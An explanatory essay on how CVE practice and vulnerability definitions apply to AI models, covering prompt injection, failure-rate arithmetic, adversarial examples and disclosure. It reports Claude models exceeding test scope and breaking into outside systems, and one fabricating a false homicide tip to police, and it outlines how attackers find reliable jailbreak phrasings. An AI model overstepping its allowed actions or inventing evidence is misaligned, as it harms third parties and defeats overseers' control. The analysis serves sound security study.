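# Applying the Software Vulnerability Concept and CVE Practice to AI Models

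## How security practice defines, numbers and fixes vulnerabilities

In computer security, a vulnerability is a condition in a product that allows someone to break the security rules of the product's owner. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has assigned numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities so that suppliers, customers and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same one. The scheme developed around ordinary software. AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, also behave in ways their developers forbid, but often in only some attempts, and developers can seldom remove the behaviour with a patch. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would change if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers.

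### One bug, from weakness to fix

Many websites store their articles, user accounts and passwords in a database and retrieve them with commands in a language called SQL. The website's program often builds these commands partly from text that visitors send, such as a search term. If the program inserts this text without precautions, a visitor can send text that the database treats as part of the command. Programmers call this SQL injection. It is a weakness, meaning a type of mistake that can occur in many products.

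A vulnerability belongs to a particular product. Ghost, an open-source program for publishing blogs and news sites, had a SQL injection vulnerability. According to its official record, the CVE Program's *Ghost has a SQL Injection in its Content API* (2026), versions 3.24.0 through 6.19.0 allowed anyone on the internet to read the site's database without logging in. The code history of Ghost (2020) dates the affected feature, which lists items in a chosen order, to 10 July 2020. The mistake therefore seems to have been present for more than five and a half years before the supplier published a fix in February 2026. When the record came out, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) noted in it that there was no sign of exploitation.

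An exploit is the act or method of using a vulnerability. An incident is a dated event in which harm or a breach of policy occurred. The Ghost incident came eleven weeks after the fix and was avoidable by then, since updated sites no longer had the vulnerability. On 7 May 2026 the security research group XLab detected attackers using the bug to copy administrators' keys out of Ghost databases. The attackers used the keys to alter articles in bulk, so that readers would see a fake verification page and install malicious software. XLab's *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* (2026) counts 156 affected domains by 10 May and more than 700 one week later, nearly half of them personal blogs.

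Attackers can also exploit a vulnerability before a patch exists. The FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023) reports that a criminal group began exploiting an SQL injection vulnerability in MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer product, on 27 May 2023, before the vulnerability was publicly known. Customers had no patch to install because the supplier did not yet know about the vulnerability.

A fix removes the vulnerability, which for Spring and colleagues means installing a patch that removes the vulnerable code or retiring the system. A mitigation makes an attack harder or less damaging but leaves the vulnerable code in place. Ghost, for example, told people who run their own copy to update to version 6.19.1 as soon as possible. As a temporary mitigation, it suggested putting a filter in front of the site to block suspicious requests, but warned that the filter might also break legitimate uses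 of the same feature. Mitigations often have such side effects, and an attacker who gets past the filter can still exploit the vulnerable code.

Incidents can also happen without any vulnerability in the product. Suppose an editor types a password into a fake login page, and the thief then signs in and defaces the site. The software worked as it should for anybody with a valid password, so there is no faulty version to list and nothing for the supplier to patch. Some of the Ghost sites risked a similar problem even after upgrading. XLab advised owners to upgrade and also to replace every key and password. A thief who had copied a key before the upgrade could presumably keep using it after the vulnerability was fixed.

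### Two ways of defining a vulnerability

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, and its definition is the broader of the two in common use. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A security policy is a rule about who may do what with a system. It need not be written down. For example, nobody at Ghost had to state that strangers may not read the administrators' keys. The causes CERT/CC recognizes include software defects, configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment. For instance, faster computers have made some older encryption methods insecure even though their code has not changed.

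The other definition specifies the kind of damage. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Confidentiality is lost when unauthorized people read data, integrity when they alter it, and availability when authorized users cannot reach the system. The Ghost bug clearly meets this definition.

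By itself, that wording leaves out policy breaches in which nobody reads or alters protected data and the service keeps running. For example, a developer may train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a user may get that help anyway by phrasing the request cleverly. This breaks the developer's policy, but it is hard to say which of the three properties was compromised. The wording also assumes that someone exploits the weakness, whereas CERT/CC refers only to conditions that allow a violation.

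The CVE Program has closed part of this gap, at least on paper, by adding the CERT/CC wording to its current definition after a semicolon. It is unclear whether a case must satisfy both halves of the definition or only one. Elsewhere, the program's rules list "another violation of security policy" as an example of a security impact, which favours the reading that one half is enough, and they leave hard cases to the judgement of whoever assigns the number. Practice is also uneven, and Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* still quotes an older CVE text that refers to a weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" and has no policy half. The older text also says that the remedy typically involves changes to code, which fits Ghost well but a trained model rather badly.

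### What a CVE number identifies and who assigns it

Spring and colleagues describe three levels, from specific to general. The first is the instance, a single computer or service that runs the vulnerable product, such as each Ghost site that had not been updated. The second is the vulnerability in the product, here the SQL injection bug in Ghost 3.24.0 through 6.19.0. CVE numbers normally apply at this level. The third is the category of weakness. A supplier writes the fix once, for the product, but someone has to install it on every instance. A supplier that also runs the service can do both, as Ghost did for its hosting customers, but people with their own servers had to install the fix themselves.

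The number, or CVE ID, consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2026-26980 for Ghost's bug. The ID lets a journalist, a supplier and a customer's scanning software refer to the same bug without comparing descriptions. The published entry for an ID, the CVE record, must name at least one affected product, describe the vulnerability and its type or cause, and link to at least one public source of information.

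The non-profit MITRE acts as the CVE program's secretariat, but the program authorises other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign IDs within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers that number the vulnerabilities in their own products. Others are research groups, government response teams or companies that run reward schemes for bug finders. GitHub, a code-sharing platform, assigned Ghost's number.

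The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the most fitting scope, often the supplier itself, has the right of first refusal to assign a CVE ID. If it declines to assign one to a publicly disclosed vulnerability, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the ID. A supplier can therefore delay an ID for a publicly known vulnerability but cannot veto it. A CNA should assign an ID when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and the vulnerability is public or soon will be, whether or not a fix is available. It may not refuse solely because the technology is AI. If it still cannot decide after an honest effort, it should err on the side of assigning.

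Two vulnerabilities should have separate CVE IDs if the supplier can fix each without fixing the other. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one ID, but products with similar bugs in separate code should receive different IDs. The program therefore counts vulnerabilities partly by whether they can be fixed independently, though a vulnerability can receive an ID even if no fix exists.

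Two other schemes attach to the record. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a list of types of weakness, which MITRE maintains, and CNAs should use it to state a vulnerability's type or cause. GitHub filed the Ghost bug under CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection, and any number of bugs in other products can carry the same label. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates technical severity from 0 to 10. The person scoring answers a fixed set of questions about the attack and its effects, and a formula turns the answers into a number. For Ghost, GitHub recorded that:

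- an attacker could strike over the internet, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by a victim;
- the harm to confidentiality and integrity was high, and the harm to availability low.

The CVSS score was 9.4, in the "critical" range. That score is the same for a hobby blog and a university's website. It also didn't reflect whether anyone was attacking Ghost sites at the time, so CISA's separate note on exploitation was useful. CVSS belongs to a different organisation, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, and has no official tie to CVE, although practitioners tend to think of the two together.

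### Disclosure, and why a number leads to a patch

The usual way to report a vulnerability is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier first so that a fix can be ready before the public hears. Publishing immediately warns both users and attackers at a time when users may not yet have a fix to install. CERT/CC describes coordinated disclosure as a process in which people keep asking what to do with the information and who else should know, until no further action or notification is needed.

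In July 2026 CISA published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. It recommends that a supplier publish a policy on how to report bugs and what testing is allowed, and promise not to sue researchers who follow the policy in good faith. After receiving a report, the supplier should acknowledge it within a few working days, judge its severity, prepare a fix or mitigation, and let the researcher check that it works. The supplier should then publish a CVE record and a customer advisory on a date agreed with the researcher.

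The period of silence before that date is the embargo. CISA and its partners caution against long embargoes, since attackers may find the same bug independently and each additional person who knows about it could leak it. They also advise against silent fixes, in which a supplier repairs a vulnerability without mentioning it, because customers who do not know the reason for an update are less likely to install it.

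The Ghost case followed this pattern quickly. Ghost thanked Nicholas Carlini, who had worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude, for disclosing the bug responsibly. GitHub reserved the number on 17 February and published the record on 20 February, when the patched version was already available. Ghost then alerted site owners through its administration pages, by email and on its forum.

A CVE number matters to organisations partly because their rules and tools depend on it. Spring and colleagues give the example of regulations that require US civilian government agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities. People usually take "known" to mean "in the National Vulnerability Database", a government catalogue that accepts only entries with a CVE ID. Companies also depend on CVE IDs through their scanning software, which identifies the version of a program a machine runs and reports the CVE IDs that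 apply to it. The security team then works through the list. Spring and colleagues concluded in 2020 that CVE IDs, more than vulnerabilities as such, determine what work gets done. In the 2026 guide, CISA likewise calls CVE records a prerequisite for the US government's own vulnerability response.

Vulnerabilities without a CVE ID tend to fall outside this routine. Wrongly set file permissions, for example, are a real vulnerability on one machine but seldom receive an ID. Having an ID doesn't guarantee action either. Hundreds of Ghost sites were still running a vulnerable version in May, although its critical score had been public since February, and most of the owners XLab warned did not reply. Organisations face the most pressure to patch when they keep an inventory of their software and answer to someone for its condition.

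### Models and the applications around them

A program like Ghost consists of written instructions, and a programmer who finds the mistaken lines can rewrite them. Spring and colleagues define machine learning as "a set of statistical tools that analyze data to infer relationships and patterns". In a language model, these patterns take the form of weights, often billions of numbers, that no programmer writes by hand. Training adjusts them little by little until the model's output fits the training examples. A developer who wants to change a behaviour usually trains the model further, which shifts many weights together and may affect other behaviour too.

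A language model's output also depends on chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software running it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The same request can therefore get a refusal on one attempt and a forbidden answer on the next. Operators can reduce the randomness, but a small change in the wording of a request may still change the answer.

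Most people use a model through an application, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool. The application gives the model standing instructions, documents and messages, and may let it act, for example by sending email or running commands. A security problem can lie in any of these parts. The Common Weakness Enumeration entry *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* covers applications that combine a developer's instructions with outside text in a way that keeps the large language model (LLM) from telling them apart. One vulnerability of this type, published in November 2026, is in DeepSeek-Reasonix, a tool built around a language model. Its record lists a patch to the tool's own code and a fixed version, 2.53.0.

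Prompt injection closely resembles SQL injection, but the remedy differs. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately, so that the text can never act as a command. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, and according to the CWE entry, it often cannot distinguish which parts are malicious. The application's developer can restrict what reaches the model and what it can do. These restrictions may fix the vulnerability in the application, but they are only a mitigation for the model, which remains as susceptible to malicious instructions as before.

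## Telling a standing flaw from an incident when outputs vary

A researcher can demonstrate Ghost's SQL injection bug with a single request, and the same request will work again. The bug exists even when nobody sends that request, so it is easy to distinguish from the incident in which attackers used it.

Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a poison, although its developer trained it to refuse. That answer is an event and may be an incident. It is also weak evidence of a lasting tendency in the model, because the next hundred people who ask the same thing may all get a refusal. Looking for a faulty line among the model's weights can't show whether the tendency exists, so someone has to ask many times and count the bad answers. The share of attempts that produce bad answers, under stated conditions, is the model's failure rate.

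In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. A single such run would have shown only that the model could do this. The observed rate was about 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate is also specific to the test conditions, in which the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to models for general release.

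Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many opportunities for failure there were, as well as how many incidents occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. After finding the fourth, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a meaningless rate, because most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to break into anything. A first scan for signs of internet access selected only 9.2 million for closer review.

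### Incident, hazard, vulnerability and flaw

Organisations that collect reports of AI failures distinguish events from conditions in different ways. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts something as an AI incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. It defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss is a hazard even though it is an event with a date. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, also accepts near harm as an incident.

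*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. This definition is broader in a different way, because a chatbot's forbidden answer can count as an incident even if the user does nothing with it. The paper defines both a hazard and a vulnerability as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The only difference it gives is that safety engineers commonly say "hazard", while security professionals say "vulnerability" when they talk about threats to software.

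The shared wording is practical because people can report a problem without first deciding whether it involves an attacker. But it hides a difference in outlook between safety and security. A safety engineer who studies train brakes wants to know how often they will fail in ordinary weather. A security professional assumes that someone is looking for the one condition in which they fail and will cause it on purpose. The two may therefore test the same AI model differently.

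"Flaw" is the broadest term in *FLARE-AI*, covering conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. This is close to CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, but the policy extends beyond security. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a disclosure process for AI modelled on the one for software. It instead defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope, meaning its stated purpose and the uses, inputs and outputs it is meant to handle.

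Their definition lets an assessor check the behaviour against a document. It also gives developers some control over what counts as a flaw, since a vague statement of purpose leaves less for a model to violate. Longpre and colleagues avoid this problem by including implicit policies, but people may disagree about what those policies are. Neither definition specifies how often a model must misbehave before it has a flaw. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open catalogue of AI failure modes, at least keeps individual reports separate from the vulnerabilities they illustrate.

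### Mistakes that developers expect

Cattell and colleagues argue that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. An investigator who examines a Ghost server can look for the malicious request and for signs that somebody used a stolen key. A language model produces harmful and harmless answers by the same kind of calculation, and neither changes its weights, so examining the model doesn't reveal when use became exploitation. The claim holds less well for the application around a model. If someone tricks an email assistant into forwarding a private message, the message leaves the organization and the mail log records it.

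Cattell and colleagues also point out that developers and users expect models to make mistakes. In their example, a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, and at most the supplier adds that email to the data for the next round of training. Even thousands of missed emails might not change how the supplier works. A report is valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter, because the supplier may then have to do more than retrain on schedule. On this view, finding a method that works repeatedly matters more than finding a single error.

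Developers consider even one occurrence of some errors unacceptable. Cattell and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from these "not-even-once" failures to problems that appear only when billions of data points are taken together. A medical system that recommends a fatal dose might be near the first end. A lending model that rejects slightly too many applicants from one town would be near the other, since no single rejection would prove a flaw. Cattell and colleagues offer no threshold and say that each case requires individual judgment.

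When outputs vary, critics and suppliers can both dispute whether errors show a standing flaw. Cattell and colleagues discuss Facebook's models for detecting hate speech, spam and harassment, which work alongside human reviewers and a complicated set of rules. A critic can collect examples that look damning even though the system performs as intended. Facebook could also reject a sound report by saying that the errors are within the normal range, which outsiders cannot check. A useful report would have to state how many attempts the reporter made and how the reporter chose them. Even then, the supplier may be unable to repeat the test, because many models run as online services whose versions users cannot see, and the reported behaviour may have disappeared after a change to the model.

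### Calculating with failure rates

The arithmetic is simple if every attempt has the same probability *p* of failure and no attempt affects another. One attempt succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts is about 63%. It is below 100% because some series of 1,000 attempts contain two or three failures and others contain none.

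| Failure rate | Chance of a failure in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Rare failures are almost certain to happen somewhere once enough people use a model. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a million relevant requests will produce about 1,000 bad outputs a day, so the developer learns very little from hearing about one of them. A "not-even-once" failure must be far rarer. To keep the chance of even one failure in a million attempts below 5%, the failure rate would have to be lower than about one in 20 million.

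Testers can seldom show that a failure rate is as low as one in 20 million. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 attempts and sees no failures. If the true rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and at higher rates even less often. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts this upper limit at 3/*n* after *n* attempts without a failure. By that rule, a tester would need about 60 million attempts without a failure to support a limit of one in 20 million.

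Checking a repair is also laborious. A programmer who has patched Ghost can send the malicious request once before the update and once after it. A developer who has retrained a model needs to compare two failure rates, *p*₁ for the old version and *p*₂ for the new one. A standard approximation for the number of attempts per version is:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

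The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 0.5%, the developer needs roughly 860 attempts with each version. The old version would then fail about 17 times and the new one about four times. For rates of 0.2% and 0.05%, the developer needs about 8,700 attempts per version.

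### When attempts are not independent

Real tests often break the assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One, for example, asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants, and the researchers asked each model every question six times.

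The five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers used the six tries per question to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged about 86% on this measure. The weakest model scored 69% on single tries and 19% on whole families. Yet nearly all the models could get at least one of the 16 answers right in almost every family, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether.

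The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a single-try accuracy of 97.8% and completed 92.4% of the families. If each answer were an independent draw, it would have completed only about 70% (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It did better than that because nearly all its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong repeatedly. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half came from questions that it failed only sometimes.

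A question that a model always gets wrong is much like an ordinary software bug, since anyone can send the question and see the error. When the model fails only intermittently, an observer can learn little from a single output. The mix of consistent and intermittent failures also affects how much a test proves. Someone who reports no failures in 3,000 attempts may have tried 3,000 different questions, or 30 questions 100 times each. In the second case, the tester knows a good deal about those 30 questions but little about any others.

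Kelly and colleagues also found that failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its close variants. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-question families with any error had errors on just one question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, with 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three questions together produced only 11 failures in 324 tries. Deciding what a vulnerability record for such a failure should describe is hard, because "fails at spatial reasoning" would be too broad and the exact wording and picture of one question would probably be too narrow to be useful.

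The rates in *Humanity's First Exam* do not apply to everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one model failed during development. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and an error such as miscounting coffee mugs does not violate a security policy. People also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions correctly in single tries without tools.

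Attackers violate the assumption of independence because they choose their inputs and reuse the ones that work. Suppose that one phrasing in 1,000 gets a model to give a forbidden answer every time it is used. Users who aren't looking for such a phrasing will see a failure rate of about 0.1%. An attacker who tries 3,000 varied phrasings has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and reusing it raises the failure rate to 100%. If the attacker posts the phrasing online, everyone who copies it gets the same result.

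An attacker may succeed even with a phrasing that usually fails. If it works in 1% of attempts, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and a computer can send them automatically. A low average failure rate therefore helps predict accidents but is weak evidence of security, unless the testers searched for bad inputs about as hard as an attacker would.

### A false tip to the police

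A case from Philadelphia involved no attacker. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that a tip about an unsolved murder arrived through a police website at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. It came from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip claimed that the sender recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic's account, states that the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the homicide investigators.

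Whether this event counts as an incident depends on the definition. No harm to the murder investigation is apparent, so under the OECD's terms it looks more like a hazard. The AI Incident Database's "near harm" might cover it. Under Longpre and colleagues' definition, a policy violation would be enough, but the policy is partly unwritten. Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to websites, open accounts, buy things, type in personal data or send anything destructive, but by the company's own account, these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Even so, a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case can be taken as implied.

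The tendency behind the event is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts behaviours into four categories, one of which is Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), adds that the company sees most of the behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That label seems to fit the false tip poorly, since no restriction blocked the model from submitting the form. A tendency to make up plausible details to complete a task would explain it better.

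Anthropic also disclosed another case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. Two cases make a lasting tendency more likely, but they don't establish a failure rate. To measure that rate, Anthropic could give the model many pages with similar forms and the same instructions, preferably on copies of real websites, and count how often it submits false information.

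The tendency could affect the police only because of the model's exposure, meaning its connection to the outside world. The test ran on randomly chosen pages of the live internet, and the model was allowed to submit forms. On a copy of the police website, the same output would have reached nobody. The real website is meant to accept tips from strangers, so the police had no vulnerability to patch. Slow detection made the exposure worse. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

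Anthropic responded with two mitigations. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This removes the exposure in those evaluations but doesn't change the model's tendency, which remains a risk for anyone else who lets the model use the web. Anthropic also said it was changing its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior". That addresses the tendency, but reducing the likelihood is a mitigation, not a fix. If the model had been submitting false information in 2% of comparable runs and the new training cut this to 0.5%, Anthropic would need the roughly 860 runs per version calculated above to have a good chance of detecting the improvement.

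Nobody tricked the model into sending the tip, so there was no exploit. But someone could use the same tendency deliberately, for example by pointing many copies of a model at police tip forms to overwhelm investigators with plausible false leads. A safety engineer would call the tendency a hazard in the first situation, and a security professional would have reason to call it a vulnerability in the second, although the model would be the same in both.

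## Applying the CVE rules to an algorithm and a trained model

A CVE record must name an affected product, but it isn't obvious which product to name when a model misbehaves in some attempts. A reporter could name the training method, which many models share, or a single trained model. Spring and colleagues considered both options in 2020 as thought experiments. Their examples were image and sound recognition programs, but developers train today's language models by the same basic method.

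### CERT/CC's note on gradient descent

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note under its own number, VU#425163. It concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as pictures with a person and pictures without one. According to the note, anyone who can influence the input to a classifier trained by gradient descent, a common method for training neural networks, can make it give a wrong answer.

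In gradient descent, the training software calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's answer is from the right one. It makes those changes and repeats the process over many examples. An attacker with a copy of the network can use much the same calculation to alter a picture little by little, without changing the weights, until the network's answer is wrong.

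In the note's notation, *f*(θ̂, *x*) is the category that a network with trained weights θ̂ gives to an input *x*. The network is vulnerable if an attacker can find a second input *x*′ such that:

- *x*′ differs from *x* by less than a small amount ε;
- *f*(θ̂, *x*) = *y*, the original category;
- *f*(θ̂, *x*′) = *y*′, a different category of the attacker's choice.

The note doesn't specify the limit ε. Spring and colleagues say that researchers like such limits because they make the mathematics tractable. They add that a real attacker who can alter a file at all can usually alter all of it.

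By 2020, researchers had made speech recognition transcribe words they chose and fooled face recognition with specially made glasses frames. On a closed road, they had used stickers to make a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. CERT/CC estimated that known attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It advised developers to include manipulated examples in the training data and to surround the model with other protections. Training on manipulated examples makes attacks much harder but does not rule them out. CERT/CC notified no suppliers, left the severity score blank and listed no CVE ID. But CERT/CC is a CNA, so Spring and colleagues asked whether it could have assigned one.

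### Who owns an algorithm, and which policy is at stake

The rules of the time were new. VulDB's *CNA Rules*, a page of a commercial vulnerability database, dates version 3.0 to 5 March 2020, two weeks before the note. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v3.0*, the program had no strict definition of a vulnerability and gave a CNA three grounds for recognising one:

- it had to do so if the product's owner considered the issue a vulnerability;
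- it should do so if it found that the issue violated the product's security policy;
- it was free to do so if a report described a negative impact.

The first ground cannot apply to gradient descent, which has no owner. For a communications protocol or an encryption method, the owner is usually the standards body that maintains the specification. Gradient descent has many variants and no such body. The researchers who published it come closest, but Spring and colleagues thought them poorly suited to maintaining it. Spring and colleagues did not consider the lack of an owner a decisive obstacle, since people also find vulnerabilities in software that its makers have abandoned.

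For the second ground, Spring and colleagues suggested that an acceptable error rate could serve as the security policy. Suppose the supplier of a face-recognition lock accepts that it will admit one stranger in 10,000. An attacker who gets in every time by wearing patterned glasses violates the intent of that policy, but if attackers are rare, the average over all visitors may stay below one in 10,000, and the lock would still meet the policy as written. The supplier would need to state a separate rate for people who try to fool the lock. Spring and colleagues conceded that security analysts find policies based on probabilities hard to reason about.

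Spring and colleagues found the third ground somewhat harder to judge, because fooling a classifier might not harm security in some products. But with so many classifiers in use, they thought it would likely harm security in others. The case for a vulnerability therefore rested on the broken policy, the likely harm and the discretion the rules left to CERT/CC.

### One number or many

Like the current rules, version 3.0 counted vulnerabilities by independent fixes and gave products with shared vulnerable code a single ID. The shared-code rule does not help with gradient descent, because programmers have implemented it many times in separate code.

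A different rule covers flaws that products inherit from a specification or from another product's functions. If the specification can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE ID. If it can't, all the affected products must share a single ID.

Spring and colleagues compared gradient descent with floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions. Floating-point arithmetic produces known rounding errors, which have caused vulnerabilities in carelessly written programs. Programmers know how to handle these errors safely, so the fault lies in each program that doesn't. But nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so the rule called for a single ID to cover every affected product in the world.

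The other assignment rules posed no obstacle, since the matter was already public, the affected systems were in customers' hands, and the matter fell within CERT/CC's role as a coordinator. CNAs were not supposed to consider factors outside the rules. Spring and colleagues concluded that, under a literal reading of the rules, VU#425163 seemed to qualify for a CVE ID.

Their review covered the CVE rules on assigning IDs. A separate chapter of the rules required each entry to name an affected product and its affected or fixed versions, which would be awkward for a mathematical procedure that has no versions. The CVE program had already handled a similar case loosely.

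### The MD5 precedent

MD5 is a hash algorithm, which condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Software can compare fingerprints to check that nobody has swapped one file for another, but this works only if people cannot construct two files with the same fingerprint. People can construct such pairs, called collisions, for MD5, and attackers could use one to forge a certificate, the digital document a website uses to prove its identity to a browser.

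The MD5 weakness has an ID, CVE-2004-2761, although it lies in an algorithm and not in any one program. The official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2004-2761*, lists the vendor, product and version as "n/a". *CVE-2004-2761* (2009) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, instead lists MD5 as a product of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that published the MD5 specification.

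The precedent shows that the CVE program will assign a number to a flaw in an algorithm and accept a record that names no real product. It is a weaker guide to what happens next. *CVE-2004-2761* (2009), published by the makers of the Ubuntu Linux operating system, marks certain versions of the Firefox browser and of a security library as fixed. Suppliers could fix their software because better hash algorithms existed and the software could stop accepting MD5. A company whose product contains a neural network has no comparable replacement for gradient descent.

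### Why many analysts preferred a CWE entry

When Spring and colleagues discussed the case with CERT/CC's analysts, several people thought VU#425163 belonged in CWE as a type of weakness. People also repeatedly worried about ownership, because nobody would act on a record without a supplier. Some also pointed out that attackers can reach some models far more easily than others. Anyone can send input to a classifier that checks uploaded photographs, while one that inspects parts inside a locked factory may never receive hostile input, yet both would have the same ID.

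The most practical objection was that many organisations require their staff to promptly fix every vulnerability with a CVE ID. For this one, staff could only add layers of protection, and the entry would stay open indefinitely. A CWE entry would warn designers without requiring staff to fix something they can't.

Security teams might also not notice that they had the problem. Suppliers rarely disclose which algorithm a product uses, so scanning software would miss the flaw and someone would have to annotate the inventory by hand. Spring and colleagues foresaw two disappointing outcomes. Organisations might never match the new IDs to their systems, or they might learn exactly which systems were vulnerable but have no fix to install. Spring and colleagues also described a better outcome, in which owners realise how many vulnerable systems they have taken on and reconsider whether they need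 them.

The paper makes no final recommendation on VU#425163 and leaves open whether the rules should change to match the analysts' intuitions or the analysts should get used to the rules. The analysts seem to have a stronger case that a CVE number would not be useful than that the flaw falls outside the definition of a vulnerability. Hardly any of them deny that attackers can exploit the flaw, but a number that covers nearly every neural network cannot help a customer tell a safe product from an unsafe one.

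### A shirt that hides its wearer

The other thought experiment assigns the CVE ID to a trained model. A research team had designed a printed T-shirt that often hid its wearer from two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, which find and label things in pictures. Both were trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. Spring and colleagues named the imaginary entry CVE-tee.

A model of this kind fits the CVE scheme better than an algorithm does because it is a downloadable file with a version and may remain in use for years. The YOLOv2 models had been available since 2016. The shirt's designers had not released their code or specified exactly which copies they tested, but their paper gave enough detail for Spring and colleagues to identify a public version of each detector as vulnerable.

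The narrower target also allows more specific advice. For gradient descent in general, CERT/CC could only recommend generic protections. For CVE-tee, a security camera operator could enforce a dress code or switch to infrared cameras and a detector trained on infrared pictures. Against infrared cameras, an attacker would need clothing that radiates heat in a deceptive pattern, which is much harder to make than a printed shirt. These measures are mitigations, because the original model file would still be just as easy to fool.

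Deciding how many CVE IDs to assign is harder. Programmers had rebuilt Faster R-CNN in several software frameworks, and other people had trained further copies on COCO or adapted existing ones. Spring and colleagues used one ID for both detectors and thought that the many versions might be similar enough to share it. But the 2020 rules required different IDs for products that had the same problem but shared no code. Even two copies of YOLOv2 are a difficult case, because the rules refer only to code. If two teams train the same program separately, their copies share its code but have different weights, and the shirt exploits the weights.

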